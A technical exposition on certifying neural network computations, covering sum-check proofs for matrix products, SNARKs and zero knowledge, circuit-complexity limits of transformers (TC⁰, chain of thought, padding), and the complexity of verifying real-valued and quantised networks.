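Liang and colleagues apply the protocol to a transformer they redesigned for the purpose. They replace softmax with a polynomial block and move the other awkward operations, such as the scaling factors in each layer, into a table of corrections. The proof shows that the output follows from the input, the weights and the corrections, but not that the corrections are right. Their checker also sends some public calculations to a second computer, and the guarantee assumes that this computer doesn't collude with the prover. The result is therefore evidence that the layered protocol suits the matrix arithmetic in a transformer, but it doesn't prove that an ordinary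 language model's complete run is correct.

The layered protocol can also make an exhaustive test quick to check. A circuit that runs the four-number network on every possible input and counts the mistakes is far wider but only slightly deeper than the circuit for one input. A checker could therefore confirm the exact accuracy with little more work than it needs for a single run. This replaces a claim about all inputs with a claim about the execution of one larger computation. The prover still has to carry out that computation, so the method is feasible only for networks with few possible inputs.

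### Checking a matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer consists of matrix products, and for these sum-check is especially efficient. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be square matrices with $n = 2^k$ rows, with the row and column numbers written in binary. If we extend each matrix to a polynomial of degree 1 in every variable, then $C = AB$ means that

$$C(x,z) = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}^k} A(x,y)\,B(y,z)$$

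for all values of $x$ and $z$, including values other than 0 and 1. Consider the product

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The three polynomials are

- $A(x,y) = 1 + 2x + y$
- $B(y,z) = 5 + 2y + z$
- $C(x,z) = 19 + 24x + 3z + 4xz$

The checker picks $x = 2$ and $z = 3$ at random and computes $C(2,3) = 100$, which is 3 modulo 97. The prover sends the polynomial $2Y^2 + 18Y + 40$, which is the expanded form of $A(2,Y)\,B(Y,3) = (5 + Y)(8 + 2Y)$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 60, which add up to 100 as required. The checker then picks $Y = 4$, where the prover's polynomial equals 144. The checker computes $A(2,4) = 9$ and $B(4,3) = 16$ itself, and their product is also 144.

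If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, $C(2,3)$ would have been 9 instead of 3, and the prover would have had to defend a false sum.

The checker evaluates each of the three polynomials once, which takes on the order of $n^2$ operations. How much work this saves depends on how fast matrices can be multiplied. The textbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI published methods in October 2026 whose exponent comes arbitrarily close to 9/4, and that on November 24 it published a proof that no exact method can do better. An unnamed internal model produced both results. Before that proof, nobody had ruled out an exponent of 2, in which case checking a large product might have taken almost as many operations as computing it.

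For matrices with 4,096 rows, the textbook method takes about 69 billion multiplications. The November paper also contains a lower bound for each size, which Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) gives as half of $n^{9/4}$ multiplications or divisions, or about 67 million here. The checker has to go through three tables of 16.8 million entries each, so the guaranteed saving at this size is small. The practical saving is much larger because ordinary software uses something close to the textbook method.

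Inside a network, the checker doesn't need the table for $C$, because the layered protocol has already reduced everything above to a claim about $C$ at a single point. The claim about the activations in $A$ passes down to the next layer. The checker would still have to read the weight matrix $B$ in full.

### From an exchange to a SNARK

A commitment lets the checker avoid reading the weights. It is a short string that ties the prover to a particular set of data. The prover can later reveal, or open, part of the data and prove that it hasn't changed.

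The simplest kind of commitment uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. The prover hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is the commitment. To open one entry, the prover supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the checker recomputes the path to the top. For a trillion entries, the prover supplies about 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes at 32 bytes each.

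In 1992 Kilian combined Merkle trees with PCPs. The prover commits to the whole PCP, the checker names a few random positions, and the prover opens those. The commitment must come first, because a prover who knew the positions in advance could write a proof that was correct only at those positions.

Sum-check needs a different kind of commitment, because it ends with a polynomial's value at a random point that is probably not in the original table. Liang and colleagues use a version of the KZG scheme, which is based on elliptic curves. Someone first generates a secret point, publishes encoded values derived from it, and erases the point. The commitment is an encoding of the polynomial's value at the secret point. For a table with $2^m$ entries, an opening takes $32 + 48m$ bytes, or 1,184 bytes for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. The published values for that matrix take up about 1.6 gigabytes.

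The exchange still requires a checker who is present to send challenges. The prover can replace the checker's challenges by hashing everything sent so far and using the result as the next challenge. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the whole exchange as a single file. Each hash has to cover all earlier messages, because a prover who knew a challenge before choosing a message could pick a false line that has the right value at that challenge.

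A prover working alone can also keep trying different messages. With the prime 97, a cheating prover would need to try only about fifty false messages to find one whose challenge doesn't expose it. Non-interactive proofs therefore need an error probability so small that no feasible number of attempts would help, which is one reason they use very large primes.

The result is a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Argument" means that it is sound only against provers with limited computing power, and "of knowledge" means that a successful prover must actually possess a valid witness. The guarantee now depends on assumptions that the PCP theorem didn't need:

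| Component | Assumption | What a cheat could do if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Open one position to two different values |
| KZG commitment | Certain elliptic-curve problems are hard, and nobody kept the setup secret | Open a polynomial to a false value |
| Challenges from a hash | The hash function behaves like a random function | Steer the exchange towards lucky challenges |

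Designers can choose which assumptions to accept. Elliptic-curve systems such as Groth16 have very compact proofs but need a secret setup. Systems such as Aurora rely on hashing and avoid that setup, but their proofs are longer.

### What zero knowledge adds

A short proof can still leak information. In the sum-check example, about 88.5 million polynomials modulo 97 have the form $a + bx_1 + cx_2 + dx_1x_2$. The messages $4X + 1$ and $11X + 5$, together with the challenge 5, rule out all but 97 of them. If the coefficients were a company's secret weights, the checker would have learned most of the information in them.

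A proof is zero-knowledge if the checker learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Formally, a program without access to the secret must be able to produce a record of the exchange that looks the same as a real one, so the record can't contain anything about the secret. Provers can achieve this by using commitments that hide their contents and masking their messages with random polynomials.

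Soundness does not require hiding the model or the input, and Liang and colleagues' protocol hides neither. But to check that a company used the same secret model for every answer, a customer needs both a public commitment to the weights and a zero-knowledge proof that each answer came from those weights.

### When the check depends on outside judgement

All these methods assume that the whole computation is specified in advance. Chiesa and colleagues consider checks that also depend on something outside the computation, such as a physician's judgement about an employee's medical records or a laboratory test of a secret molecule. They model this outside part as an oracle, a function that the prover and the checker can both query but can't look inside. The prover wants to show that some confidential data passes the check without revealing the data.

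They prove that no protocol can do this for every such computation, even if the checker may take as long as the computation itself. Their counterexample is a table of random bits with $2^m$ rows and $m$ columns, which only the oracle can look up. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is which row. In the molecule example, each row would be a structure and each column a test.

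For large $m$, the chance that no such row exists is more than 36%. In that case, a cheat can pick a row at random and run the honest prover's program on a copy of the table with that row changed to all zeros. The program sends the same messages that it would send if the altered table were real. A checker with the altered table would have to accept them, but the actual checker has the real table and has to reject them. The tables differ only in the chosen row, so the checker can decide correctly only by looking at that row. It has almost no chance of finding the row by luck, so the honest prover's messages must be enough to identify it, and they therefore reveal the secret.

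This argument doesn't use PCPs. It also applies to debate, in which a second AI system challenges the first. It doesn't apply to ordinary execution claims, because a forward pass doesn't query an oracle. It also doesn't rule out a private check for a specific laboratory test, since real test results have more structure than random bits.

The positive result uses PCPs and requires the oracle to sign its answers digitally. The prover can then keep a record of all the questions, answers and signatures. Checking this record is an ordinary computation, because anyone can verify a signature without asking the oracle again. The prover commits to a PCP showing that a valid record exists, and the checker opens a constant number of positions, as in Kilian's protocol. Chiesa and colleagues use a PCP whose opened positions reveal nothing about the secret. A cheating prover may pass a single run with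 probability up to about three-quarters, but repetition makes that probability negligible.

Apart from reading the claim, the checker's work grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. The construction's only cryptographic assumption is a hash function for which nobody can find collisions. The physician or laboratory that signs the answers must also be trustworthy, because it sees every question, including the confidential data in it, and could make a false claim pass by signing a false answer.

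## Fixed depth: what a network can compute and what it can check

A transformer's fixed depth lets a checker work through it layer by layer, but also limits what the transformer can compute in one forward pass. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If each gate computes its output as soon as its inputs are ready, the depth determines how long the circuit takes, no matter how many gates it has.

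Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups, and a list of $n$ moves, such as "swap cups 1 and 3", rearranges the cups. To find where the ball ends up, a person would follow the moves one at a time. A circuit can instead combine neighbouring moves, because two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement. One layer of small circuits turns 1,024 moves into 512, the next turns those into 256, and after ten layers only one rearrangement is left. Nobody knows whether a circuit could find the ball with a depth that doesn't grow with $n$. Much of the theory about the limits of transformers assumes that no such circuit exists.

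### Threshold gates, TC⁰ and NC¹

NC¹ is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth proportional to $\log n$, using gates with at most two inputs. The cup problem is in NC¹, and David Barrington proved in the 1980s that it is as hard as any other problem there.

TC⁰ circuits also have polynomial size, but their depth must stay the same for every $n$. Their gates can have any number of inputs and can be threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a fixed value. The node $h_1$ in the twelve-clause network was a threshold gate, since it output 1 when at least two of its three inputs were 1. A threshold gate with a thousand inputs can test in one step whether most of them are 1. This makes threshold circuits good at counting, and therefore at arithmetic. They can add or multiply $n$ numbers in constant depth.

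Both classes describe families of circuits, with a separate circuit for each input length. A family is uniform if one simple program can produce the circuit for any length. The classes fit inside one another and inside P:

$$\text{TC}^0 \subseteq \text{NC}^1 \subseteq \text{NL} \subseteq \text{P}$$

NL contains the problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory. Its hardest problems include deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one given point to another. Most researchers believe that all these classes differ, but nobody has proved that any two of them do.

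### Why one forward pass stays in TC⁰

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that uniform TC⁰ circuits can simulate a log-precision transformer. Such a transformer has fixed depth and width, and each of its numbers has at most $c \log_2 n$ bits for some constant $c$.

The precision limit matters because a circuit can compute any function of a few bits by looking up the answer in a table. A function of $k$ bits needs a table with $2^k$ rows. The circuit uses one AND gate to recognise each row and one OR gate to assemble each bit of the answer, so its depth stays constant. With $k = c \log_2 n$, the table has only $n^c$ rows, which is polynomial. The simulation then goes through the transformer in order:

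1. **Starting lists.** The list of numbers for each token depends on the token and its position. Both take on the order of $\log n$ bits to describe, so a table can supply the list.
2. **Attention scores.** Each score depends on the lists at two positions. Those lists contain a fixed number of short numbers, so tables can supply the score and its exponential, for all pairs of positions at once.
3. **Mixing.** Each position has to add up to $n$ exponentials and up to $n$ weighted entries. Together these have too many bits for a table, but threshold gates can add $n$ numbers in constant depth. The circuit rounds each sum to $c \log_2 n$ bits, and another table does the division.
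4. **Ordinary nodes.** Each node has a fixed number of short inputs, so one table is enough.

If each layer takes 12 levels of gates, a transformer with 96 layers becomes a circuit of depth 1,152. Increasing the input from a hundred tokens to a million makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

Logarithmic precision is a reasonable compromise. A number with $\log_2 n$ bits can identify any position in an input of length $n$. With a fixed number of bits, attention could not spread evenly over a very long input, because each weight of $1/n$ would round to zero. With $n$ bits per number, the tables would have $2^n$ rows and the argument above would fail. But threshold circuits can do arithmetic on long numbers without tables, and David Chiang used this in 2024 to extend the result to polynomially many bits.

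### What this rules out

If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed transformer can find the ball in a single pass for lists of every length. An explanation claim that such a network follows the moves and finds the correct cup for any list must then be false at some length, even if the network has passed every test so far.

The theorem doesn't give that length, and it may be far longer than any input the network will ever receive. A 100-layer network that follows one move per layer can follow only 100 moves. If it instead combines neighbouring moves, using two layers per round, it could in principle handle $2^{50}$ moves. So for a model with a limited input length, the theorem can't refute an explanation that uses this kind of shortcut, but it does rule out the claim that a fixed set of layers implements a general method for lists of any length.

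### Checking a trace in parallel

Now suppose the list of moves comes with a trace that records the ball's position after every move:

| Move | Ball under cup |
|---|---|
| Start | 2 |
| Swap 2 and 5 | 5 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 5 |
| Swap 4 and 5 | 4 |

A checker can test every row against the row above it in parallel, then combine the results with one AND gate. It can test row 900 without computing rows 1 to 899, because the trace already contains row 899. Constant depth is therefore enough to check the trace, though probably not to produce it.

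*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for chains of deductions. It represents statements as points in a directed graph and valid inferences as edges. In a graph with the edges A→C, A→D, B→E, C→E, D→B and E→F, for example, the chain A, C, E, F proves that F follows from A. The checker confirms that the chain starts at A and ends at F, and that each of its three steps is one of the six edges. Checking the steps takes 18 comparisons, which a circuit can make all at once. A chain with $k$ steps in a graph with $m$ edges takes $km$ comparisons, so longer chains and larger graphs need more gates but no more depth. Checking such chains is therefore in TC⁰.

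Finding the chain is harder. When each inference has one premise, this is the path problem for directed graphs, which is as hard as any problem in NL. When an inference can need several premises, as in "B and C together imply D", finding the chain is as hard as any problem in P. Checking stays easy if each line names the earlier lines it uses. The checker must also confirm that those lines come earlier, because otherwise it could accept a chain that derives B from C and C from B without independently establishing either.

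A broken chain doesn't prove that the conclusion is unreachable, since a different chain might work. Proving that takes another certificate, which can be a set of points. In the graph above, the set containing D, B, E and F shows that C does not follow from D. The set includes D but not C, and no edge leads out of it, so no chain starting at D can reach C. A checker can test each edge separately here too.

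Cook's table extends this to every polynomial-time computation, because each cell depends on only three cells in the row above. So a constant-depth circuit can check computations that it almost certainly couldn't carry out. But it needs the whole trace as input, and the trace may be far longer than the problem.

Feng and colleagues' theorem also doesn't establish that a single network can check chains of every length. To turn their checking circuit into a transformer, they rely on a result that lets the list of numbers at each token grow with the input, but a trained model's lists have a fixed length.

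### How written steps add depth

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its answer. The model runs one pass per token, so a thousand tokens allow a thousand passes, each building on the last. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that fixed-depth transformers allowed to write polynomially many tokens can solve exactly the problems in P.

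They cannot solve more than that, because an ordinary computer can simulate polynomially many passes in polynomial time. To show that they can solve all of P, the proof has a transformer imitate a Turing machine and write one token per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. The next step depends on the symbol now under the head. To find that symbol, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get the head's position, then retrieves the most recent token that wrote on that square. If there is none, it reads the original input. A constant number of layers can do this, given slightly idealised versions of attention and normalisation.

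Transformers gain little from writing out only about $\log n$ steps, but with a number of steps proportional to $n$ they can simulate any machine with a fixed set of states, which is enough for the cups example.

This record is much shorter than Cook's table, because it has $T$ tokens for $T$ steps instead of up to $T^2$ cells. Checking it still takes constant depth, but requires gates that can count, such as threshold gates, because the head's position at each step is the sum of its earlier moves.

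Text supplies depth only if it contains the intermediate results that later steps need. For the cups, these are the ball's position and the number of the move the text has reached. If the model writes the position only after every tenth move, it must combine ten moves internally for each line, which a few extra layers can handle. If it writes only the halfway position, each half is still the same kind of problem and still grows with the list. A sentence such as "I will follow the moves carefully" adds tokens but no intermediate result.

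A finished text can also be much quicker to check than to write. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a single pass can confirm a text that took a thousand passes to write, because that pass scores every position at once. This establishes the execution claim that the model would have written exactly this text, but not that the steps in the text are valid.

### Blank tokens and repeated layers

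Padding tokens are blanks added to the input before a pass. The network processes them all in parallel and writes nothing there for a later pass to read, so they add space for parallel computation but no depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many padding tokens solve exactly the problems in uniform TC⁰, again assuming an idealised kind of attention. This closes the gap in the checking argument, because the lists at each token can now keep a fixed length. Checking a chain of 100 deductions against a graph with 1,000 edges takes 100,000 comparisons, and the network can make each one at its own padding token.

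A network can also gain depth without writing out steps, by applying the same block of layers repeatedly. With padding and about $\log n$ repetitions, transformers solve exactly the problems in TC¹, which is defined like TC⁰ except that the depth may grow with $\log n$. This is enough to find paths by doubling. In the first round the network works out which points are at most two edges apart, in the next round which are at most four apart, and so on, so twenty rounds cover paths of more than a million edges. Because this method works within TC¹, Feng and colleagues are mistaken when they state that finding paths exceeds even TC¹ under a standard conjecture.

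The hardest problems in P probably cannot be solved even with $(\log n)^2$ or $(\log n)^3$ repetitions. Every known method for solving them takes a long sequence of steps.

### From being able to check to learning to check

All these theorems are about whether suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and may instead find weights that do something else that happens to work on the training examples.

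Experiments on producing answers agree fairly well with the theory. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track the state of small machines, and the depth the transformers needed closely matched the theory's prediction. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues found that written steps greatly improved the accuracy of shallow transformers at composing rearrangements like those of the cups.

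The evidence on checking is weaker. Feng and colleagues tested three models with one to two billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. One model wrote several candidate solutions, and either the same model or a different one scored them. The researchers then measured how much more often the top-scoring candidate was correct than the first one written. In most cases the largest improvement was positive and came from a different model's scores.

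This suggests that the scores contain useful information about which solutions are correct. But each score was the sum of the log-probabilities that the scoring model gave to the tokens, so it measured how likely that model was to write the same text. The procedure didn't test whether each step followed from the steps before it. The sum also tends to favour short solutions, because extra tokens can only lower it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any of these models had learned the parallel check described in the theorem.

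Feng and colleagues then trained the models on their own solutions, making larger changes where a solution did less to predict the group's final answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the problem set, and the largest improvements from selection shrank by 26% to 40% in total. This decrease means that choosing among several solutions had less to add to the first one, not that the models became worse at checking. Even after training, the best model answered only about 26% of the problems correctly in the hardest set, which involved simultaneous equations.

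### What is proved and what is conjectured

The results on what transformers can do, including the checking of traces and the power that written steps add, are proved, and so is the result that one pass stays in TC⁰. The claim that a single pass can't follow the cups, find paths or carry out general deductions is a conjecture, because it depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹, NL or P, respectively.

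A single pass cannot solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, and this limit does not depend on any conjecture. A machine with logarithmic memory can simulate any uniform TC⁰ circuit, and machines with polynomial memory can provably solve more problems than machines with logarithmic memory.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have separated TC⁰ from NC¹. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, listed the question as open on 10 August. On 24 November, Lance Fortnow wrote that the new proof of VP ≠ VNP gives no technique for separating traditional classes. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), he explained that proving P ≠ NP would require showing, among much else, that every possible set of neural network weights fails on some problem.

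How far away is a proof? Tell (2025), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds*, points out that nobody can even show that TC⁰ circuits fail on some problem in NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. This is open even for circuits of depth two, if their design may differ arbitrarily from one input length to the next. Two results from 2026 improved the bounds at that depth:

- Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, found a function that needs at least about $n^{2.5}$ gates. Earlier bounds had stopped short of $n^2$.
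- Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR*, proved that another function needs nearly $n^3$ wires, even if the circuit has to be right on only slightly more than half of all inputs.

Neither bound implies the other, because a gate can have up to about $n$ wires, so a circuit with $n^3$ wires may have only $n^2$ gates. Both functions require exponential time and an oracle that instantly answers NP problems, yet nobody has ruled out depth-two circuits for them with $n^{10}$ gates.

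At greater depths, the known lower bounds are barely above linear. A threshold circuit of depth $d$ that determines whether its input contains an odd number of 1s needs at least about $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires, with $c \approx 2.41$. At depth 10 with a million inputs, this is about 0.2% more than one wire per input. According to *TC0 wires*, a modest improvement would prove that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. It would be enough to show a bound of the same form, for every $c$ above 1, for one of the hardest problems in NC¹.

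The most recent advance concerns circuits of unlimited depth. Outside researchers noticed a bound on element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether a list contains duplicates, in the proof about matrix multiplication that OpenAI published on 24 November. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the bound as $n(\log n)^a$ gates for some positive $a$. Infobae reports that all earlier bounds of this kind for general Boolean circuits grew only in proportion to $n$. The result can't separate TC⁰ from NC¹, because a constant-depth circuit can solve element distinctness by comparing all pairs at once.

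One obstacle is the natural proofs barrier of Razborov and Rudich. Many lower-bound proofs identify an easily tested property that a large share of all functions have but no function with small circuits has. Such a property would distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, which only look random. TC⁰ circuits can compute functions that cryptographers believe are pseudorandom. If they are, no proof of this type can show that a function lies outside TC⁰.

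Wide agreement among researchers is also weaker evidence than it used to be. Computational Complexity reported that AI systems refuted three widely believed hardness conjectures in October 2026. One was the exponential time hypothesis, which held that solving certain formulas with $n$ variables takes time exponential in $n$. None of these refutations bears directly on TC⁰, but they are a reason to treat the equality as an open possibility when a result holds "unless TC⁰ equals NC¹".

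### A depth limit that rounding removes

In *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, Krishnan and Mossel (2026) prove a lower bound on depth without assuming any conjecture, but it applies only to networks that compute exact real numbers. Their function assigns a prime to each input bit and outputs the square root of the product of the primes whose bits are 1. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, the input 101 gives $\sqrt{10}$.

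A deep, narrow network can compute this by keeping a running value $a$. For each bit $x$ with prime $p$, it computes

$$\text{ReLU}(a - Mx) + \text{ReLU}(\sqrt{p}\,a - M(1-x)).$$

The constant $M$ is so large that one of the two terms is always zero. If $x=0$ the result is $a$, and if $x=1$ it is $\sqrt{p}\,a$. The whole network needs $n+1$ layers but only a few nodes in each.

A shallow network can't do the same because it has too few paths from the inputs to the output. The weights along each path multiply to a fixed number. For any input, each node is either on or off, so the output is the sum of some of these numbers. The function's $2^n$ outputs are square roots, and none is a combination of the others with rational coefficients, so producing them all takes at least $2^n$ fixed numbers. A network with depth $d$ and width $w$ has on the order of $w^d$ paths, so $w^d$ must be at least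 on the order of $2^n$. With 1,000 input bits and 1,000 nodes per layer, the network needs about 100 layers.

The limit no longer applies if the network may round its output. A TC⁰ circuit of size polynomial in $n$ and $N$ can compute the first $N$ bits by adding logarithms and then exponentiating.

Krishnan and Mossel also explain why a similar theorem for yes-or-no outputs would be so hard to prove. For a whole number $z$, the expression $\text{ReLU}(z+1) - \text{ReLU}(z)$ equals 1 if $z$ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU nodes can therefore replace any threshold gate, and a ReLU network can imitate a threshold circuit with at most twice the circuit's depth. If ReLU networks of polynomial width and reasonable precision had to get deeper as $n$ grows to compute some explicit yes-or-no function, that function would lie outside TC⁰, and nobody has proved this for any explicit function.

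## Continuous values: real numbers, rounding and hardware

Krishnan and Mossel's depth limit disappears once a network may round its output. Rounding also affects certificates, because the same weights define different functions under different arithmetic. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, distinguish three versions of a network: the ideal function over the real numbers, a floating-point program, and an integer model that does all its arithmetic on short whole numbers with fixed rounding rules.

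Even a single node can show the difference. Suppose it has weights 2, 1 and 1, no bias, and inputs 128, 1 and 1:

| Arithmetic | Output |
|---|---|
| Real numbers | 258 |
| Integer model with outputs from 0 to 255 | 255 |
| bfloat16, adding from left to right | 256 |
| bfloat16, adding the last two products first | 258 |

In bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format that many AI chips use, a certificate for this node's output has to specify the order of the additions as well as the rounding.

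### Real numbers with known weights

A real number can have infinitely many digits, but many questions about ReLU networks have short certificates anyway. Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(3x - 1), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(1 - 2x), \quad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Suppose the question is whether $y$ can be as small as 1/3. The certificate can be the statement that both nodes are active. The checker then replaces each ReLU with the sum inside it, which gives $y = (3x-1) + (1-2x) = x$. This leaves a linear program (a set of linear equations and inequalities) with the constraints $3x - 1 \geq 0$, $1 - 2x \geq 0$ and $x \leq 1/3$. Its only solution is $x = 1/3$, so $y$ can be as small as 1/3.

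*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) describes this method for ReLU networks of any size. The certificate has one bit per node, which records whether the node is active, and the checker can solve the linear program in polynomial time. Finding the right pattern of active and inactive nodes is the hard part, and makes the problem NP-complete.

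The solution is also short if we write it as a fraction. The number 1/3, for example, has endless decimal and binary expansions, but the fraction takes only a few bits. The checker can look for a solution at a corner of the allowed region, where as many constraints hold with equality as there are unknowns. Cramer's rule then gives each unknown as one determinant divided by another. With 1,000 unknowns and whole-number coefficients below 256, each determinant is smaller than $(1{,}000 \times 256)^{1{,}000}$, so it has at most 18,000 bits.

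The exact values in a single run of a ReLU network also stay manageable in length. In each layer, multiplying by an 8-bit weight adds 8 bits, and summing 4,096 products adds at most 12. Starting from 8-bit inputs, the values after 100 layers have at most 2,008 bits.

Attention is worse because, even without softmax, it multiplies a score, which is itself a product of two values, by a third value. The number of bits per value can therefore triple in each layer. Starting from 8 bits, it can reach about 470,000 after 10 layers and $10^{20}$ after 40. For a transformer with a fixed number of layers, this is technically a constant factor, but the trace would be too large to store.

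*On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (Doron-Arad, 2025) uses such growth to show that deciding whether a deep network can fit given data is probably not in NP, even if every weight must be −1, 0 or 1. Suitable weights can be written down briefly, but a checker might be unable to evaluate the network with them because the values inside it become too long. The theorem depends on two unproved conjectures. It also doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks, because it uses unusual activation functions that multiply and divide.

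### When the weights are unknown

The linear program works because the weights are known constants. In training, the weights are unknowns that multiply other unknowns. For example, a network that applies the same weight $w$ twice in a row turns an input of 1 into $w^2$. It outputs 2 only if $w = \pm\sqrt{2}$, which is irrational.

The general version of this problem, called the existential theory of the reals, is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that can be translated into this one in polynomial time. It includes NP and lies inside PSPACE, and most researchers expect it to differ from both.

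*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proved that training is as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ. If ∃ℝ is larger than NP, there is no general system of short certificates for claims that some weights fit given data within a given error. The proof used specially designed networks, which left open whether ordinary ones were easier to train. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that training is just as hard for networks with every possible connection between neighbouring layers, even ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. With only one output, the problem is in NP.

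Bertschinger and colleagues also proved that irrational weights can be unavoidable. For every algebraic number (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients), they construct rational training data that such a network can fit exactly only with weights that involve that number. Describing a weight as "the positive root of $w^2 = 2$" avoids writing out infinitely many digits, but for some data even the shortest exact description takes more than polynomially many bits.

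In practice, training doesn't require an exact fit with the smallest possible network. A network with more hidden nodes than data points can always fit the data, provided no input appears with two different outputs. Rounded weights may also be good enough, and Bertschinger and colleagues suggest that approximate training could therefore be in NP, though they knew of no proof.

The weights of a trained network are already finite strings of bits, so the hardness of finding them doesn't prevent a short certificate for what the network does with them. A similar hardness matters for certificates only if the weights are uncertain, for instance because of memory faults or the natural variation in analog chips. Wurm proved that deciding whether any such variation can cause a bad output is ∃ℝ-complete, even if each weight can vary only within a very small interval and the network has no nonlinear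 functions. With fixed weights, the same networks are easy to verify because they only compute linear functions.

Wurm's construction forces two unknowns $a$ and $b$ to satisfy $ab = 1$ by using one uncertain weight in two places. One connection outputs the weight itself, which must equal $b$. Another multiplies $a$ by the weight, and the result must equal 1. More precise manufacturing doesn't make the problem easier, because the equation is just as difficult inside a narrow interval.

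### Exponentials

Softmax leads outside polynomials altogether. Applied to the scores $x$ and 0, it gives the first one the share

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{e^x}{e^x + 1},$$

which is the sigmoid function, itself a common activation. If $x$ is a fraction other than zero, this value is transcendental, meaning that it isn't a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients. An exact trace of a transformer over the real numbers therefore can't even list its values as roots.

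For a single run, a checker can still calculate as many digits as it needs. Enough digits will show which of two next-token scores is larger if they differ, but no number of digits can confirm that they are exactly equal.

Questions about all inputs are harder. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) study networks that can combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of ReLU. They prove that an algorithm for verifying all such networks exists if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentiation. Such an algorithm exists for statements without exponentiation, but whether one exists for statements with it is Tarski's exponential function problem, which dates from the 1950s and was still open when they wrote. So it was unknown whether any algorithm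 could verify every network in this class, let alone whether the answers have short certificates.

A small tolerance removes the difficulty. Deciding whether the output can reach at least $-\varepsilon$, instead of exactly 0, is NP-complete, as for ReLU. A certificate can then be an input with a limited number of digits, because a small enough change to the input changes the output by less than $\varepsilon$.

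### The error from rounding

An integer model avoids endless digits by definition. In the version Henzinger and colleagues use, a node adds up whole-number products, divides by a power of two, rounds down, and replaces any result outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. If every value has 8 bits, the trace has 8 bits per node, plus the bits needed for the sums inside the nodes. But the trace certifies a run of the integer model, and the original network may behave differently.

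How far apart can they be? Suppose each node has $n$ inputs, all activations lie between 0 and 1, and anything larger becomes 1. Write $\hat{w}$ and $\hat{x}$ for the rounded versions of a weight $w$ and an activation $x$. The error in one product is

$$\hat{w}\hat{x} - wx = \hat{w}(\hat{x} - x) + (\hat{w} - w)x.$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the incoming activations, $\delta$ the largest error in a weight, and $A$ the largest sum of the absolute values of the rounded weights going into any one node. With exact biases, the sum for a node is wrong by at most $A\varepsilon + n\delta$. ReLU and the upper limit never increase a difference between two numbers. Rounding the node's output adds at most some further error $\eta$, so the error after the layer is at most

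$$A\varepsilon + n\delta + \eta.$$

If the network's inputs are exact, repeating this for $L$ layers gives

$$\varepsilon_L \leq (n\delta + \eta)\,(1 + A + A^2 + \cdots + A^{L-1}).$$

Take 1,024 inputs per node, 16-bit weights between −1/8 and 1/8, and 16-bit activations, all rounded to the nearest available value. Then $\delta = 2^{-19}$ and $\eta = 2^{-17}$, and each layer adds an error of about 0.002. What happens next depends on $A$:

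| Layers | $A = 1$ | $A = 2$ | $A = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 2.0 | $7 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 100 | 0.20 | $2 \times 10^{27}$ | $2 \times 10^{146}$ |

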